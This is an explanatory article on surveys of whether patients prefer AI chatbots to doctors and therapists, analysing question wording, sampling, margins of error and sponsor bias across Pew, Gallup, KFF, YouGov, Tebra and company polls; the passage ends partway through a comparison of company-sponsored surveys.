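# Surveys of patient preference for AI chatbots over human clinicians and therapists: what they find and what they can show

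## What these surveys measure and how to read one

Surveys of patient preference for AI chatbots ask members of the public, or people already in treatment, whether they would turn to an AI system for medical advice or emotional support, and sometimes whether they would choose it over a doctor, nurse or therapist. Polling organisations, universities and health software companies have run many of them since OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and their headline findings conflict. In 2023 Tebra, which sells software to medical practices, announced that one patient in four was more likely to talk to an AI chatbot than to attend therapy. But Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI*, based on a December 2022 survey, reported that a large majority of Americans did not want a chatbot to support their mental health. *Americans Are Open to AI in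 Healthcare* (Pasquini, 2026) reported that US adults largely reject AI that works without human oversight, in which a clinician can review and overrule what the AI says or decides.

Headlines about these surveys conflict, even though respondents gave the answers behind each one. Part of the conflict is only apparent, because if a quarter of respondents prefer a chatbot, three quarters do not, and a headline writer can pick either figure. The rest comes from differences in what respondents had in mind, how the pollster worded the question, and who answered.

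### What the respondent has in mind

"AI" in a health question can mean at least four things. The most familiar is a general-purpose chatbot, a conversational AI system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude that was not built for health care. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 3,488 US adults whether they ever use a chatbot "like ChatGPT, Gemini or Copilot", and 51% said yes. Gallup uses the broader phrase "AI tool or chatbot". *Americans Turning to AI to Supplement Healthcare Visits* (Raynes and Maese) reports that, among people in Gallup's poll who had recently used AI for health information, 61% said they used general chatbots and 55% said they used AI inside web search, such as Google's summaries. So someone who only reads the AI summary at the top of a search page can count as a user in Gallup's poll and reasonably answer no to Pew's question.

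A therapy chatbot is a conversational AI system built or sold to give psychological support. In 2024 YouGov's *Can an AI chatbot be your therapist?* described a "confidential" chatbot to respondents, a word that probably suggests a dedicated service with privacy promises more than it does ChatGPT. In practice, people also take their troubles to general-purpose systems. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI isn't ready to be your therapist* (2025) describes a qualitative study by Marc Zao-Sanders in which "therapy/companionship" ranked first among the uses of generative AI. Such a ranking doesn't show what share of the population uses AI this way, though readers can easily assume it does.

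An AI nurse is an AI agent, often speaking by phone, that does patient-facing tasks usually left to a nurse, such as check-in calls. Patients seldom choose to use one, because a hospital, clinic or insurer sets up the calls. A survey question about an AI nurse is therefore closer to asking whether patients would tolerate one than whether they would seek one out.

Another kind is the AI that a respondent's own clinician uses, to read a scan or take notes during an appointment. Patients often don't know whether it has been used. When Pew Research Center asked whether any provider had ever used AI in their care, 16% said yes, 37% said no and 46% were not sure. More than four in five US physicians use AI in their practices, according to Texas 2036's *AI is reshaping how some Americans get health information*. A patient can also welcome software that double-checks an X-ray and not want an AI therapist,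 so openness to one of the four kinds is weak evidence of openness to another.

### Five questions that headlines run together

Pollsters ask whether people have used AI for health, would be comfortable with it, would be willing to use it, trust it, or prefer it to a human. The answers can differ a great deal even when the same company asks about the same subject in the same week. YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* combines two surveys, each of about 1,100 US adult citizens, from the days around 1 April 2026. Six percent had used AI for therapy, and another 17% had not but would consider it. If they were seeking therapy, 23% would be comfortable working with an AI therapist instead of having an in-person visit, and 66% would be uncomfortable. Ten percent thought AI was better than people at conducting therapy. A news report could cite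 6%, 10%, 17% or 23% as the share of Americans who favour AI therapy.

Use is what respondents report having done, and the figure depends on the period covered, so "ever" gives a larger number than "in the past 30 days". Comfort is how they feel about an imagined situation, and they can express it without having to act on it. Willingness is closer to a prediction of behavior, though "would consider" is a much weaker commitment than "would use". Trust is a belief about whether the information is right, and people use AI without trusting it more often than one might expect. About a third of the recent users in Gallup's study said they distrusted the health information they had gone to AI to get.

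Only a preference question requires respondents to compare the two. A person can be comfortable with both a chatbot and a therapist and still want the therapist. A judgement of quality doesn't establish preference either, since someone may think a chatbot is the worse therapist but choose it because it is free. Tebra's figure shows how easily these measures are confused. The company's longer write-up, on Kareo's website, first describes a quarter of respondents as "more likely" to talk to a chatbot than attend therapy, then a few paragraphs later describes a quarter who would "prefer" one. Someone who would never go to therapy in any case could be more likely to talk to a chatbot without preferring it.

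Many preference questions also force respondents to pick one option, with no "both" or "not sure" answer. This matters more when many people are undecided, as they are on this topic. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 17% of adults said chatbots do more to help people who use them for support with depression, and 36% said they do more to hurt. The other 47% said neither or not sure, and a forced choice would have pushed them to one side or the other.

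### What people say, and what they choose

All five kinds of answer are self-reported. A stated preference is what a person says they would choose. A revealed preference is what their actual choices show when both options are open to them. That condition matters because if a woman types her symptoms into a chatbot at two in the morning, with no clinic open until Monday, her choice shows that she prefers a chatbot to nothing, but not whether she prefers it to a doctor.

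It helps to distinguish substitution, the use of AI in place of care a person would otherwise have sought, from use alongside that care. Some pollsters ask about substitution directly. King's College London's *Use of AI in healthcare* found that one in seven people in the UK had used a chatbot instead of contacting a GP (a family doctor) or another health service. An American Psychological Association survey, covered by Scientific American, found use alongside care: 35% of more than 1,200 psychologists had patients who treat AI as an auxiliary therapist. Because that is a share of psychologists, one with a single such patient counts the same as one with thirty, so the number of patients could be small or large. Substitution is hard to measure because respondents have to know what they would have done without the chatbot, and many questions about a mild rash would never have reached a doctor.

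Researchers can also study preferences without asking people to state them. In a blind comparison, people judge answers without knowing whether a human or an AI wrote them. If researchers then tell some of the judges the source of an answer, the change in ratings caused by that information alone is the label effect. Together, the two measures show how much of a dislike for AI advice comes from the advice itself and how much from its label, but neither involves people choosing who will care for them.

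### Who answers

Pew Research Center and Gallup run probability panels, which are standing groups of survey-takers who can join only by invitation. The pollster selects them at random, usually from lists of home addresses or phone numbers, so that it can project the results to the whole population. YouGov's April figures come from an opt-in panel, whose members volunteered, often for payment, after seeing an advertisement or a rewards website.

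Pollsters invite people at random, but those people still decide whether to take part. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports how many people were lost at each stage, from recruitment to the June survey. Of the people invited to a first recruitment survey, 12% responded; 74% of those agreed to join the panel; 40% of the joiners were still active when the June survey began; and 86% of the panelists sampled for it completed it. Multiplied together, these rates give an overall response rate of 3%. Pollsters partly correct for these losses by weighting, which means counting each respondent as more or less than one person until the sample matches the population on known characteristics. Pew's include age, education, race, party and how often people use the internet. Internet use matters for questions about chatbots because a sample with too many heavy internet users would presumably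 also have too many chatbot users. Weighting cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured, such as a liking for new gadgets.

Opt-in samples, made up of volunteers, are less accurate on average than probability-based panels. Pew Research Center's *Comparing Two Types of Online Survey Samples* (2023) compared three samples of each type with 28 benchmarks, mostly from federal surveys and official records. The probability panels were off by an average of 2.6 percentage points and the opt-in samples by 5.8. All three opt-in samples overstated the share of adults with a food allergy (9%) by an average of about six points.

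One cause is what pollsters call bogus respondents, who click through surveys for the reward and tend to answer yes to any question. *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (Mercer, 2026) describes an opt-in survey of 11,114 US adults in which 10% claimed to have visited the International Space Station. Before screening, 7% answered yes to at least ten of fifteen yes-or-no questions. Screening out people who failed trap questions like the one about the space station reduced that share to 1%, but 7% of the remaining respondents still answered an open-ended question with gibberish, irrelevant text or apparent AI output, down from 12% before screening.

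Respondents who say yes to everything distort results most when the true share is small. If they make up 7% of a sample, a true share of 50% shows up as about 53 or 54%, while a true share of 3% shows up as 10%. Courtney Kennedy, who directs survey methods at Pew Research Center, says in its *Q&A* on threats to polling that opt-in polls can match probability polls on the opinions of adults as a whole but go wrong on young adults and rare behaviours. Surveys about AI therapy have both problems, because their headline group is usually the under-30s and the behaviour is fairly rare (6% in YouGov's figures).

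### The base and the margin of error

Every percentage is a share of some group, and that group is its base. In Pew's June survey 55% of chatbot users said they use chatbots to get health information quickly. Pew put the question only to the 51% of adults who use chatbots at all, so the share of all adults is

0.51 × 0.55 ≈ 0.28, or 28%.

A majority of chatbot users can be a little over a quarter of all adults, and both numbers are correct. The same conversion applies to triage, which means deciding how urgently a person needs care, and from whom. Of chatbot users, 29% use one to help decide whether to see a provider, which is about 15% of all adults. Treating a share of users as a share of all adults inflates the number, and a press release that gives a share "of users" often leads to a headline about "Americans".

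The margin of error describes how far a result may stray because the pollster interviewed a sample and not everyone. For a simple random sample, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n)

where *p* is the percentage, written as a fraction, and *n* is the number of people interviewed. The margin is largest when *p* is 0.5, so pollsters normally publish that figure. Gallup's study of AI and health, which appears in West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026), interviewed 5,660 adults. With *p* = 0.5, p(1−p) is 0.25; dividing by 5,660 gives about 0.0000442, whose square root is about 0.00665; and 1.96 times that is 0.013, or 1.3 points. Gallup publishes ±2.1.

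The gap comes from weighting and the design of the panel. Gallup (2022) explains that it usually draws a stratified sample, inviting more people from groups that respond less, and then weights for each person's chance of selection and for age, gender, education, ethnicity and region. Unequal weights make a survey less precise because a few heavily weighted people can swing the result. Statisticians call this loss a design effect. Langer Research Associates' *MoE Machine*, an online calculator, gives the formula as the sum of the squared weights, divided by the square of their sum and multiplied by *n*. If half of 100 respondents count as 0.5 of a person and the other half as 1.5, the design effect is 1.25, and the 100 interviews carry as much information as 80 unweighted ones. Gallup's margin of ±2.1 implies a design effect of about 2.6, so its 5,660 interviews carry roughly as much information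 as 2,200 unweighted ones. Pew's 3,488 interviews, with a published margin of ±1.8, are equivalent to nearly 3,000, so Pew's survey is more precise despite its smaller sample.

Subgroups have wider margins, since fewer people stand behind each number. For chatbot users alone Pew's rises to ±2.5.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research, the professional body for US pollsters, states in *Margin of Sampling Error/Credibility Interval* (2023) that the margin of sampling error does not apply to opt-in polls, whose respondents had no known chance of selection. Some companies publish a "credible interval" instead, as the Harris Poll did with ±2.7 points for Merck Manuals' *More than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026). This is written the same way but depends on the pollster's modelling assumptions, which may be hard to check.

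Even for a probability panel, the margin of error covers only sampling error. It leaves out errors from bad wording, people who never respond and people who answer carelessly. Election polls give some idea of how much these add, because they can be checked against an official count. Morris, in *Polling Uncertainty, Explained*, compared 10,443 US election polls with the certified results and found that about 23% missed by more than their theoretical margin, where sampling error alone would produce about 5%. Polls about choosing a chatbot over a doctor can't be checked this way, because there is no official count of the patients who would.

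## National polls with random samples

Gallup, Pew Research Center and KFF (2026), a non-profit that researches US health policy, each surveyed a random sample of American adults about AI and health between October 2025 and June 2026. All three found that between a quarter and a third of adults used AI for health.

| Pollster | Interviews | Adults | Who counts as a user | Share of all adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
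| Gallup, with West Health | 27 October to 22 December 2025 | 5,660 | Anyone who has used an AI tool or chatbot for health information or advice | 25% |
| KFF | 24 February to 2 March 2026 | 1,343 | Anyone who went to AI for physical or mental health advice in the past year | 32% |
| Pew | 22 to 28 June 2026 | 3,488 | Anyone who ever uses a chatbot for at least one of eight health reasons | 34% |

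### How many people use AI for health

Pew asked the 1,919 respondents who use chatbots whether they ever do so for each of eight "health and medical reasons", such as working out what is causing symptoms or making sense of lab results. Pew's figure counts everyone who said yes to at least one (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*).

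KFF found that 29% of adults had consulted an AI tool about their physical health in the past year and 16% about their mental health. Since 32% had done at least one, about 13% had done both, and about 3% had consulted AI only about their mental health.

The latest poll in the table has the highest figure, probably because it listed specific uses, which reminds people of uses they might otherwise forget, though some of the increase may be growth. Someone who says no to a general question about health information may say yes when the list mentions lab results. Polls that asked a single question found 22% and 25%, while polls that asked in parts found 32% and 34%. The 22% comes from an earlier Pew poll on gathering health information from chatbots, which appears in the Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026). Pew published it only four months before the 34% result. Overall chatbot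 use hardly changed in the first half of 2026 (49% in February, 51% in June), so a rise of half in health use over a similar period would be surprising.

All of these figures probably miss some exposure to AI. In KFF's poll, 68% of adults had looked for health information through a search engine in the past year, and some may have read an AI summary without thinking of it as using AI. Health professionals remained the most common source, at 80%.

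KFF's 16% for mental health is also higher than the 6% of YouGov's respondents who had used AI for therapy, but it covers more kinds of use. In KFF's poll, 11% of adults had looked up symptoms or general information about a mental health condition, 11% had asked for coping skills, and 9% had talked through personal concerns as they might with a companion. Only the last of these resembles therapy, and 9% is not far from 6%.

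### What users think of the answers

Most people who use AI for health are mildly pleased with it. Of the 1,306 Pew respondents who use chatbots for health, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% said it was of little or no help. In KFF's poll, 92% of users were at least somewhat satisfied with what AI told them about their physical health, but only 19% were very satisfied. For mental health, the shares were 85% and 27%.

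These ratings are biased upward because they come from people who use AI. Pew's question covered those who "ever use" a chatbot for health, so it probably missed people who tried one, got a useless answer and gave up. KFF's one-year window includes more people who gave up, and its ratings are still high, so the bias may be modest.

The two pollsters seem to contradict each other on trust. Raynes and Maese found that among people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 33% trusted the information, 33% neither trusted nor distrusted it, and 34% distrusted it. Only 4% trusted it strongly, or roughly 1% of all adults. In KFF's poll, 69% of AI users trusted AI tools "a great deal" or "a fair amount" to give reliable health information, and 62% of those who had used AI for mental health trusted it on that subject.

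The answer options probably explain this difference. Gallup offered a neutral middle position, and a third of users took it. In the other poll, which had none, lukewarm users probably settled on "a fair amount". The difference in who was asked cannot explain the gap, because Gallup's group had used AI more recently and should, if anything, trust it more. It would be a mistake to report that a third of users trust AI, or that two thirds do, without giving the answer options. Strong enthusiasm is rare in both polls.

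Among people who had not used AI for the purpose, 18% trusted it for physical health and 16% for mental health, about 50 points lower than among people who had. Trust could lead people to try AI, or trying it could build trust. KFF interviewed each person once, so its data can't separate the two explanations.

KFF found that 41% of people who had used AI for health, or 13% of all adults, had entered personal medical information such as test results or a doctor's notes. Of these, 65% were concerned about the privacy of that information. Among Pew respondents who used AI for health, 29% said they would be extremely or very comfortable sharing such information with a chatbot, 42% somewhat comfortable, and 26% not too or not at all comfortable.

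Opinion is more negative when the subject is emotional support. *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026), by the same three Pew researchers, reports answers from all 3,488 respondents. On loneliness, 39% said chatbots do more to hurt the people who use them for support and 19% said they do more to help. The split was similar on depression but much closer on stress, at 29% to 22%. Between 27% and 33% were not sure, depending on the problem. The question asks about other people ("people who use them"), so someone who finds a chatbot calming could still answer that chatbots hurt more than they help. The researchers mention that the question was asked at a time of high-profile cases, so a respondent may well have had a news story in mind.

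### Which tasks people would hand over

Pew's June survey also covered AI inside the health system, and Pasquini published those results in October 2026. For each of eight tasks, respondents could say they were open to AI doing it alone, open to AI doing it with a final human review, or opposed to AI having any part.

Translating for a patient drew the most support, with 52% accepting AI with human review, 26% accepting it without review, and 12% wanting no AI. Solid majorities were open to AI scheduling appointments, more often with human review than without. About half or more accepted AI with human review for analysing scans and explaining lab results.

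Insurance claims were at the other end, where 46% wanted no AI at all and 5% were open to AI deciding alone. The share who would accept AI with a human reviewer must be above a third, since 40% of White adults, 45% of Hispanic adults, 39% of Black adults and 65% of Asian adults were open to AI either with a reviewer or alone. Few people would let AI make a diagnosis by itself.

So respondents object more when the patient has more to lose, and human review removes much of their objection. But it is unclear what they meant by review. It could mean a radiologist reading every scan afresh or clicking "approve" on forty in a row, and the question doesn't distinguish between the two.

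In the same survey, 71% said it was extremely or very important that a provider tell them when AI is involved. Pew asked half the sample, 1,737 people, about specific tasks. Eighty-one percent wanted to be told if AI was making a diagnosis or analysing a scan, 72% if it was taking notes during an appointment, and 56% if it was only scheduling one. Fifty-four percent thought they had little or no say over whether their provider uses AI, and 63% wanted more say.

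In the best-known result, reported by Pasquini, 47% of adults expected AI to make the relationship between patients and doctors worse and 10% expected it to make it better. *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), an article on the local news site Fingerlakes1.com, gives further results from the survey. On the privacy of health information, 51% expected things to get worse and 8% expected them to get better. On cost, 26% expected things to get worse and 19% better, while on access to care 20% expected things to get worse and 31% better. For patients' health, 37% expected better outcomes, 36% worse, and 26% not much difference.

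At least half of adults had little or no confidence in how insurers, AI companies or the government would handle AI in health care, compared with 25% for doctors. Many people evidently use AI for health questions without much confidence in the companies that make it.

### Rising use and falling openness

In August 2024, 33% of US adults told Pew they had ever used a chatbot. By June 2026, 51% said they use one. Between the two polls, Pew changed its wording from "Have you ever used" to "Do you ever use", which should exclude people who tried a chatbot once and stopped. The real growth is therefore probably larger than 18 points.

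Over much the same period, the share of Americans open to AI being part of their own care fell from 52% in 2024 to 42% in 2026 in a national poll by Ohio State University's Wexner Medical Center, which the Health Policy Institute of Ohio summarised. A drop of ten points is hard to put down to chance. If each round interviewed about 1,000 people, a common size for such polls, the margin of error on the difference between them would be

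1.96 × √(0.52 × 0.48/1000 + 0.42 × 0.58/1000) ≈ 0.044,

or 4.4 points, and somewhat more after weighting.

Young adults also became more pessimistic in Pew's surveys. The share of adults under 30 who expected AI to lead to worse health outcomes rose from 29% in 2022 to 45% in 2026. The share of pessimists also rose by 11 points among Hispanic adults and 12 among Black adults. But the share of adults aged 65 and over who expected better outcomes rose 8 points to 42%, and opinion in the population as a whole barely changed. The fall in openness is therefore less general than the Ohio State figures alone suggest.

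Some support for it comes from Switzerland, where *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two waves of a survey from before and after generative AI became popular. Respondents rated the use of AI in various decisions, including medical diagnosis, from 1 (not acceptable at all) to 5 (definitely acceptable). For diagnosis, people with a general education rated AI 0.28 points lower than the study's reference group did in the first wave and 0.49 points lower in the second, so the gap between educational groups widened as AI spread.

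Use of AI can grow while openness to it falls because the polls cover different things. The growth is in general-purpose chatbots, which people open on their own phones and can ignore. Ohio State asked about AI in care from a hospital or doctor, where the patient has less control.

Pew had already asked about mental health chatbots in its December 2022 survey. The sample was 11,004 adults, according to the technology news site IT-Online. According to MobiHealthNews' *Survey*, an article about the results, 79% would not want to use an AI chatbot if they sought mental health support, and 20% would. Among people who had heard of such chatbots, 71% would not. Among all adults, 46% thought only people who were also seeing a therapist should use them.

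That question and the help-or-hurt question of 2026 are too different to show a trend, but the 2022 answers can be roughly compared with later behaviour. In 2022 one adult in five could imagine wanting such a chatbot, and by early 2026 about one in six had used AI for their mental health within a single year, though often only to look something up.

In the same 2022 survey, 57% expected AI to worsen the relationship between patients and providers, ten points more than in 2026. Public opinion may have softened, but in 2026 between 22% and 32% of respondents said they were unsure about effects of this kind, and some of them might have answered "worse" if pressed.

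### Who is more willing

Use and approval vary with age in opposite directions. The figures below, all from Pew's June 2026 survey, are percentages of all adults in each age group.

| Age | Use a chatbot for health | Comfortable if their own doctor used AI for diagnosis and treatment | Say chatbots do more to hurt people who use them for loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 44% | 23% | 49% |
| 30–49 | 40% | 29% | 40% |
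| 50–64 | 32% | 34% | 36% |
| 65 and over | 17% | 34% | 32% |

Young adults use chatbots for health more than twice as often as people over 65, but they are the least comfortable with a doctor who relies on AI and the most likely to think chatbots harm lonely people. Their heavy use does not mean they are the most enthusiastic about AI medicine. Older adults are less negative partly because many have no view. When asked about chatbots' effect on lonely people, 40% of those 65 and over were not sure, compared with 15% of those under 30.

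Income and education follow a simpler pattern, in which the groups that use AI most also approve of it most. Among upper-income adults, 48% use chatbots for health, compared with 28% of lower-income adults. Among Pew's upper-income respondents, 43% were comfortable with a doctor using AI and 55% expected better health outcomes from it, compared with 22% and 25% of lower-income respondents. Even for prescription refills, 86% of upper-income adults were open to AI, compared with 59% of lower-income adults. Among four-year college graduates, 44% use chatbots for health, compared with 23% of people with no more than a high school education. In Pasquini's *Appendix* (2026), 41% of people with a postgraduate degree were comfortable with a doctor's use of AI, compared with 30% of all adults, and men were more comfortable than women (36% to 24%).

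Mental health is an exception to the income pattern. KFF found that 30% of uninsured adults had used AI for mental health advice in the past year, compared with 14% of insured adults. The shares were 21% for Black adults, 19% for Hispanic adults and 12% for White adults. Young and Hispanic adults are more likely to lack insurance, so these differences overlap, and KFF's figures don't show how much each factor contributes on its own. Use of AI for physical health did not differ by insurance status. Uninsured people may be turning to chatbots because they can't get a therapist, and lower-income users did cite cost more often, so higher use doesn't show that they prefer chatbots.

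Pew's figures for Asian Americans are the highest of any racial or ethnic group in almost every comparison. About 56% use chatbots for health, and they are the only group in which more people said chatbots help with loneliness than said they hurt (37% to 25%). But Pew interviewed Asian adults only in English, so these results leave out recent immigrants and others who don't speak the language well.

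The widest gap is by attitude toward AI. Among adults who feel more excited than concerned about its spread, 60% use chatbots for health, compared with 21% of those who feel more concerned than excited.

### Outside the United States

The broadest international evidence comes from the Global Digital Wellbeing Survey, which the King Abdulaziz Center for World Culture in Saudi Arabia helped launch with support from the oil company Aramco. *Your psychological needs predict whether you will accept an AI companion* (Dolan, 2026) describes an analysis by Magnus Liebherr and colleagues of survey answers from 35,018 internet users in 35 countries. Respondents rated how willing they were to let an AI diagnose a medical condition, advise them on a minor mental health challenge, teach their child or act as a day-to-day companion.

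Willingness was highest in the Arab, East Asian, South Asian and Sub-Saharan African country groups and lowest in the Nordic and Germanic groups, with the United States and Britain in between. For the companion, 62.5% were willing in Sub-Saharan Africa and 32.9% in the Nordic countries.

The researchers published in 2026 but collected the answers in 2023, before most people had asked a chatbot about their health. The respondents were internet users, which matters little in Sweden but a lot in countries where many adults are offline and poorer than those who are online. The team could not establish that the questions meant the same thing in every culture, so part of the gap between countries such as Nigeria and Norway may come from how readily people say yes to survey questions.

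*Who lets AI take over?* (Yankouskaya, Almourad and colleagues, 2026) analysed 30,994 people in 35 countries and the same four roles. The overlap in authors suggests that it drew on the same data. Bournemouth University, where Yankouskaya works, announced that 45% of people globally and 25% in the UK would trust AI as their doctor, and that 61% globally and 41% in the UK would be happy to use it for counselling.

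These percentages should be read with caution. The university also put the global share who would use an AI companion at over three quarters, well above the 62.5% in Dolan's article, which Liebherr's team offered as an example of a high figure. On teaching children, the university's global figure is one half, while the team's example of a high regional figure is 38.1%. Presumably the two analyses drew the line between willing and unwilling at different points on the answer scale. If so, counting lukewarm answers such as "maybe" as willing can raise a headline figure by well over ten points. The announcement also opens by saying that British adults are happy to use ChatGPT for "mental health support", which is a broader commitment than taking advice on a minor problem.

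In a newer Oxford Internet Institute survey of the British public, *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) concluded that people who use AI tools are increasingly turning to them for emotional advice and companionship. That conclusion covers only people who use AI tools, so the King's College London finding that one person in seven had used a chatbot instead of contacting a health service is a better guide to the population.

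Ipsos, a market research firm, interviewed 19,000 adults aged 18 to 75 in 18 countries for the insurer AXA in January and February 2026. Euronews (2026) reported that more than six in ten seek mental health advice through AI, although 45% are dissatisfied with what they get. KFF's figure for American adults, from almost the same weeks, was 16%. National differences alone could hardly explain a fourfold gap. The AXA figure may cover only people who already use AI, or it may count any question that touches on stress or sleep.

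### Which polls ask for a preference

The Health Policy Institute of Ohio headlined its summary of the Pew and Ohio State polls "Most patients prefer providers for medical advice." The Pew numbers it quotes, 36% for social media and 22% for chatbots, are shares of people who had used each source, so they don't show which source people prefer.

None of the Gallup, KFF or Pew results above comes from a question that made people choose between an AI and a human. Gallup and KFF asked about use, trust and the reasons for use. Ohio State asked about openness, and the 35-country survey measured willingness without offering a human alternative. Liebherr's team acknowledged that its scenarios were hypothetical.

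Pew's question about the eight tasks comes closer to measuring preference, since it compares AI alone with AI plus a human reviewer and with no AI, but it still measures only what people are open to.

Verasight's *Where people draw the line on AI in healthcare*, a May 2026 poll of 1,000 adults, named both a human and an AI in its question. It asked for which tasks people would "only trust a human healthcare provider versus an AI agent". Most chose only a human for adjusting medicines, concerns about medication and emotional support. The result is clear for those three tasks, but it concerns trust rather than preference, and anyone who did not insist on a human might prefer the AI or be content with either.

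## Polls by companies and on volunteer panels, including polls about AI nurses

Companies often ask whether people would rather deal with an AI or a human, a question national pollsters leave out. Most of these companies survey volunteers from online panels, and most sell something that a favourable result could help promote. Neither fact makes a figure false, and some company polls agree closely with careful random samples. But the sponsor decides what to ask, which answers to offer and which number to put in the headline, and those decisions explain much of why the polls disagree.

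### Where "one in four" comes from

In July 2025 the television station Fox 11 LA published *Therapists share concerns using ChatGPT for mental health support*, a story about people who use ChatGPT as a free therapist. It includes the claim that one in four Americans is more likely to talk to an AI chatbot than to attend therapy, which it credits to Tebra, a practice-software company. The claim appears just below current ChatGPT statistics, such as 2.5 billion prompts a day, and has no date, although Tebra had collected the answers more than two years earlier.

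Tebra ran its survey online in the spring of 2023, according to its *New Survey Shows Perceptions of AI Use in Healthcare Are Changing* (2023). The survey must have finished by late April, when ChatGPT was less than five months old, because Becker's Hospital Review took some of the results from a Tebra release dated 27 April. Tebra surveyed 1,000 Americans and, separately, 500 health professionals. The 1,000 Americans had an average age of 41, and 54% were millennials (then roughly 27 to 42 years old) and 12% were baby boomers, according to the longer write-up on Kareo's website.

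Tebra didn't print the question in either document, and its two paraphrases, "more likely" and "prefer", differ in meaning. The wording of its other results also differs between the documents. In the longer write-up, 53% felt that AI can't replace the experience of a human health expert. In the release, the same 53% felt that AI is a tool to augment providers, which is a more favorable view of AI. The write-up calls the respondents "Americans", while the release calls them "patients".

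The trade press picked up both paraphrases almost at once. Shryock's *What patients and doctors really think about AI in health care* (2023) listed "more likely" among the key findings and used "prefer" further down. Fox 11 used the weaker paraphrase, "more likely", in 2025. A day later, the news aggregator Ground News summarised the Fox story. Its summary, *Therapists share concerns using ChatGPT for mental health support* (2025), changed the claim to one in four Americans "prefer AI chatbots over therapy" and attributed it to "a study". Its readers could not tell that a software company had commissioned the poll, or that the answers dated from ChatGPT's first months.

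In 2026, the consulting firm EY asked 1,000 people in Germany about their recent use of AI, and 23% said they had used it in the past six months to get health information quickly without a doctor's appointment. osna.fm's *One in Four Germans Turn to AI for Health Advice, Study Reveals* reported that nearly a quarter "prefer" to use AI rather than see a doctor. But EY counted everyone who had used AI this way, whatever their reason, and some of them surely couldn't get an appointment.

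Two other Tebra results received much less attention. Only 16% of the respondents were extremely or very comfortable with clinicians using AI to diagnose them, as Becker's reported, and 43% said they preferred human interaction and touch. A third result, that 80% of those who had turned to ChatGPT for therapy advice found it an effective alternative, probably came from very few people. Just 5% of the sample had asked ChatGPT for medical advice of any kind, or about 50 people. If the therapy group was no larger than that, the margin of error on the 80%, even in a perfectly random sample, would be

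1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2/50) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 points in either direction.

Tebra sells software to independent medical practices and now offers AI tools that write visit notes and draft replies to online reviews. The therapy figure does little to help it sell these products. Tebra benefits more from the findings that one in four respondents wouldn't visit a provider who refuses to embrace AI and that 52% would seek out one who uses it for faster care, because these give clinics a reason to buy.

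Tebra's figure of one in four is about right as a measure of openness to AI for mental health support. In Pew's survey of December 2022, 20% said they would want a chatbot if they sought such support, and in 2026 YouGov found that 23% were comfortable with an AI therapist in place of an in-person visit, though 49% were very uncomfortable. Tebra's respondents may well have been answering a similar question. But there is little support for the stronger claim that a quarter of Americans would pick a chatbot over a human therapist if they could have either.

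### Three sponsors and their questions

Three larger polls from 2025 and 2026 are useful to compare because their sponsors sell different things. They are BetterHelp's *How We're Really Doing* (2026), Salesforce's *The health consumer mandate in the age of agentic AI* (2026) and a survey by the consulting firm BCG.

| Sponsor | What it sells | Who answered | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|
| BetterHelp | Online sessions with licensed therapists | 2,000 US adults, March 2026 | 74% would never trust AI more than a licensed professional |
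| Salesforce | AI agents for hospitals, clinics and insurers | 3,200 adults in 8 countries, March and April 2026 | Patients are three times more likely to trust an agent in their doctor's portal than a public chatbot |
| BCG | Advice to companies and health systems, including on AI | 13,353 internet users in 15 countries, November 2025 | Most prefer a clinician assisted by AI to a clinician alone |

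**BetterHelp.** The statement that 74% agreed with is about trust, so a person can agree with it and still use a chatbot every night. Someone who trusts a chatbot and a therapist equally can also agree. The other 26% don't necessarily trust AI more, since some may have been unsure and others may have objected to the word "never". The wording slightly favours the human because it describes the professional as licensed but doesn't specify the kind of AI.

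BetterHelp also has a stake in AI. It describes its goal as a "clinically governed" model that combines AI with therapists, and one of its survey questions suits that model well. The question asked whether privacy, affordability, comfort and other qualities would be better with AI or with a hybrid of therapist and AI. Respondents could not choose a therapist working without AI. In *Why People Are Using AI for Mental Health*, BetterHelp nonetheless wrote that people who had used AI "consistently chose human therapists over AI" for discretion and emotional nuance. If this claim comes from the hybrid question, BetterHelp counted answers favoring the hybrid as answers favoring human therapists.

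The company gives its margin of error as under 2%. For 2,000 people and the usual 95% confidence, the formula for a simple random sample gives

1.96 × √(0.25/2000) ≈ 0.022,

or 2.2 points. A margin under 2 would take at least 2,401 interviews, or a lower confidence level of 90%. It would also take a random sample, and BetterHelp probably didn't have one. BetterHelp's *Mentales Wohlbefinden in Deutschland* (2026), the German edition, credits the fieldwork to Dynata, a market research firm that runs large volunteer panels. The American survey ran on exactly the same dates.

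BetterHelp's figure for use is still believable. The company found that 15% of Americans currently use AI for mental health support, up six points in a year. In KFF's random sample, interviewed at almost the same time, 16% had used it for this purpose in the past year.

Harmony Healthcare IT, which manages patient data for hospitals, reported that nearly one in three Americans had used AI as a form of therapy, about five times YouGov's 6%. It also reported that 55% of those who had tried AI therapy called it more effective than traditional therapy. As with Pew's ratings, people who gave up on a chatbot are probably missing, and some of those who praised it may never have seen a therapist. Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT may be the largest provider of mental health support*, had a better comparison group, AI users who had also been in therapy. About three quarters of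 them rated the chatbot at least as good as a human therapist. But the researchers surveyed only people who already used AI, which they acknowledged had probably influenced the result.

Salesforce's "three times" figure comes from one question about which of two AI systems people would trust more. Sixty-two percent picked an agent inside their doctor's secure portal, 18% picked a public chatbot or an agent on a general health website, and 20% didn't know. About 3.4 times as many people chose the portal agent, but that doesn't show they trust it three times as much. Patients who distrusted both systems and would much rather talk to a nurse could express that only by answering "don't know". Salesforce sells the kind of agent that goes into a portal, and the question compared it only with free competitors.

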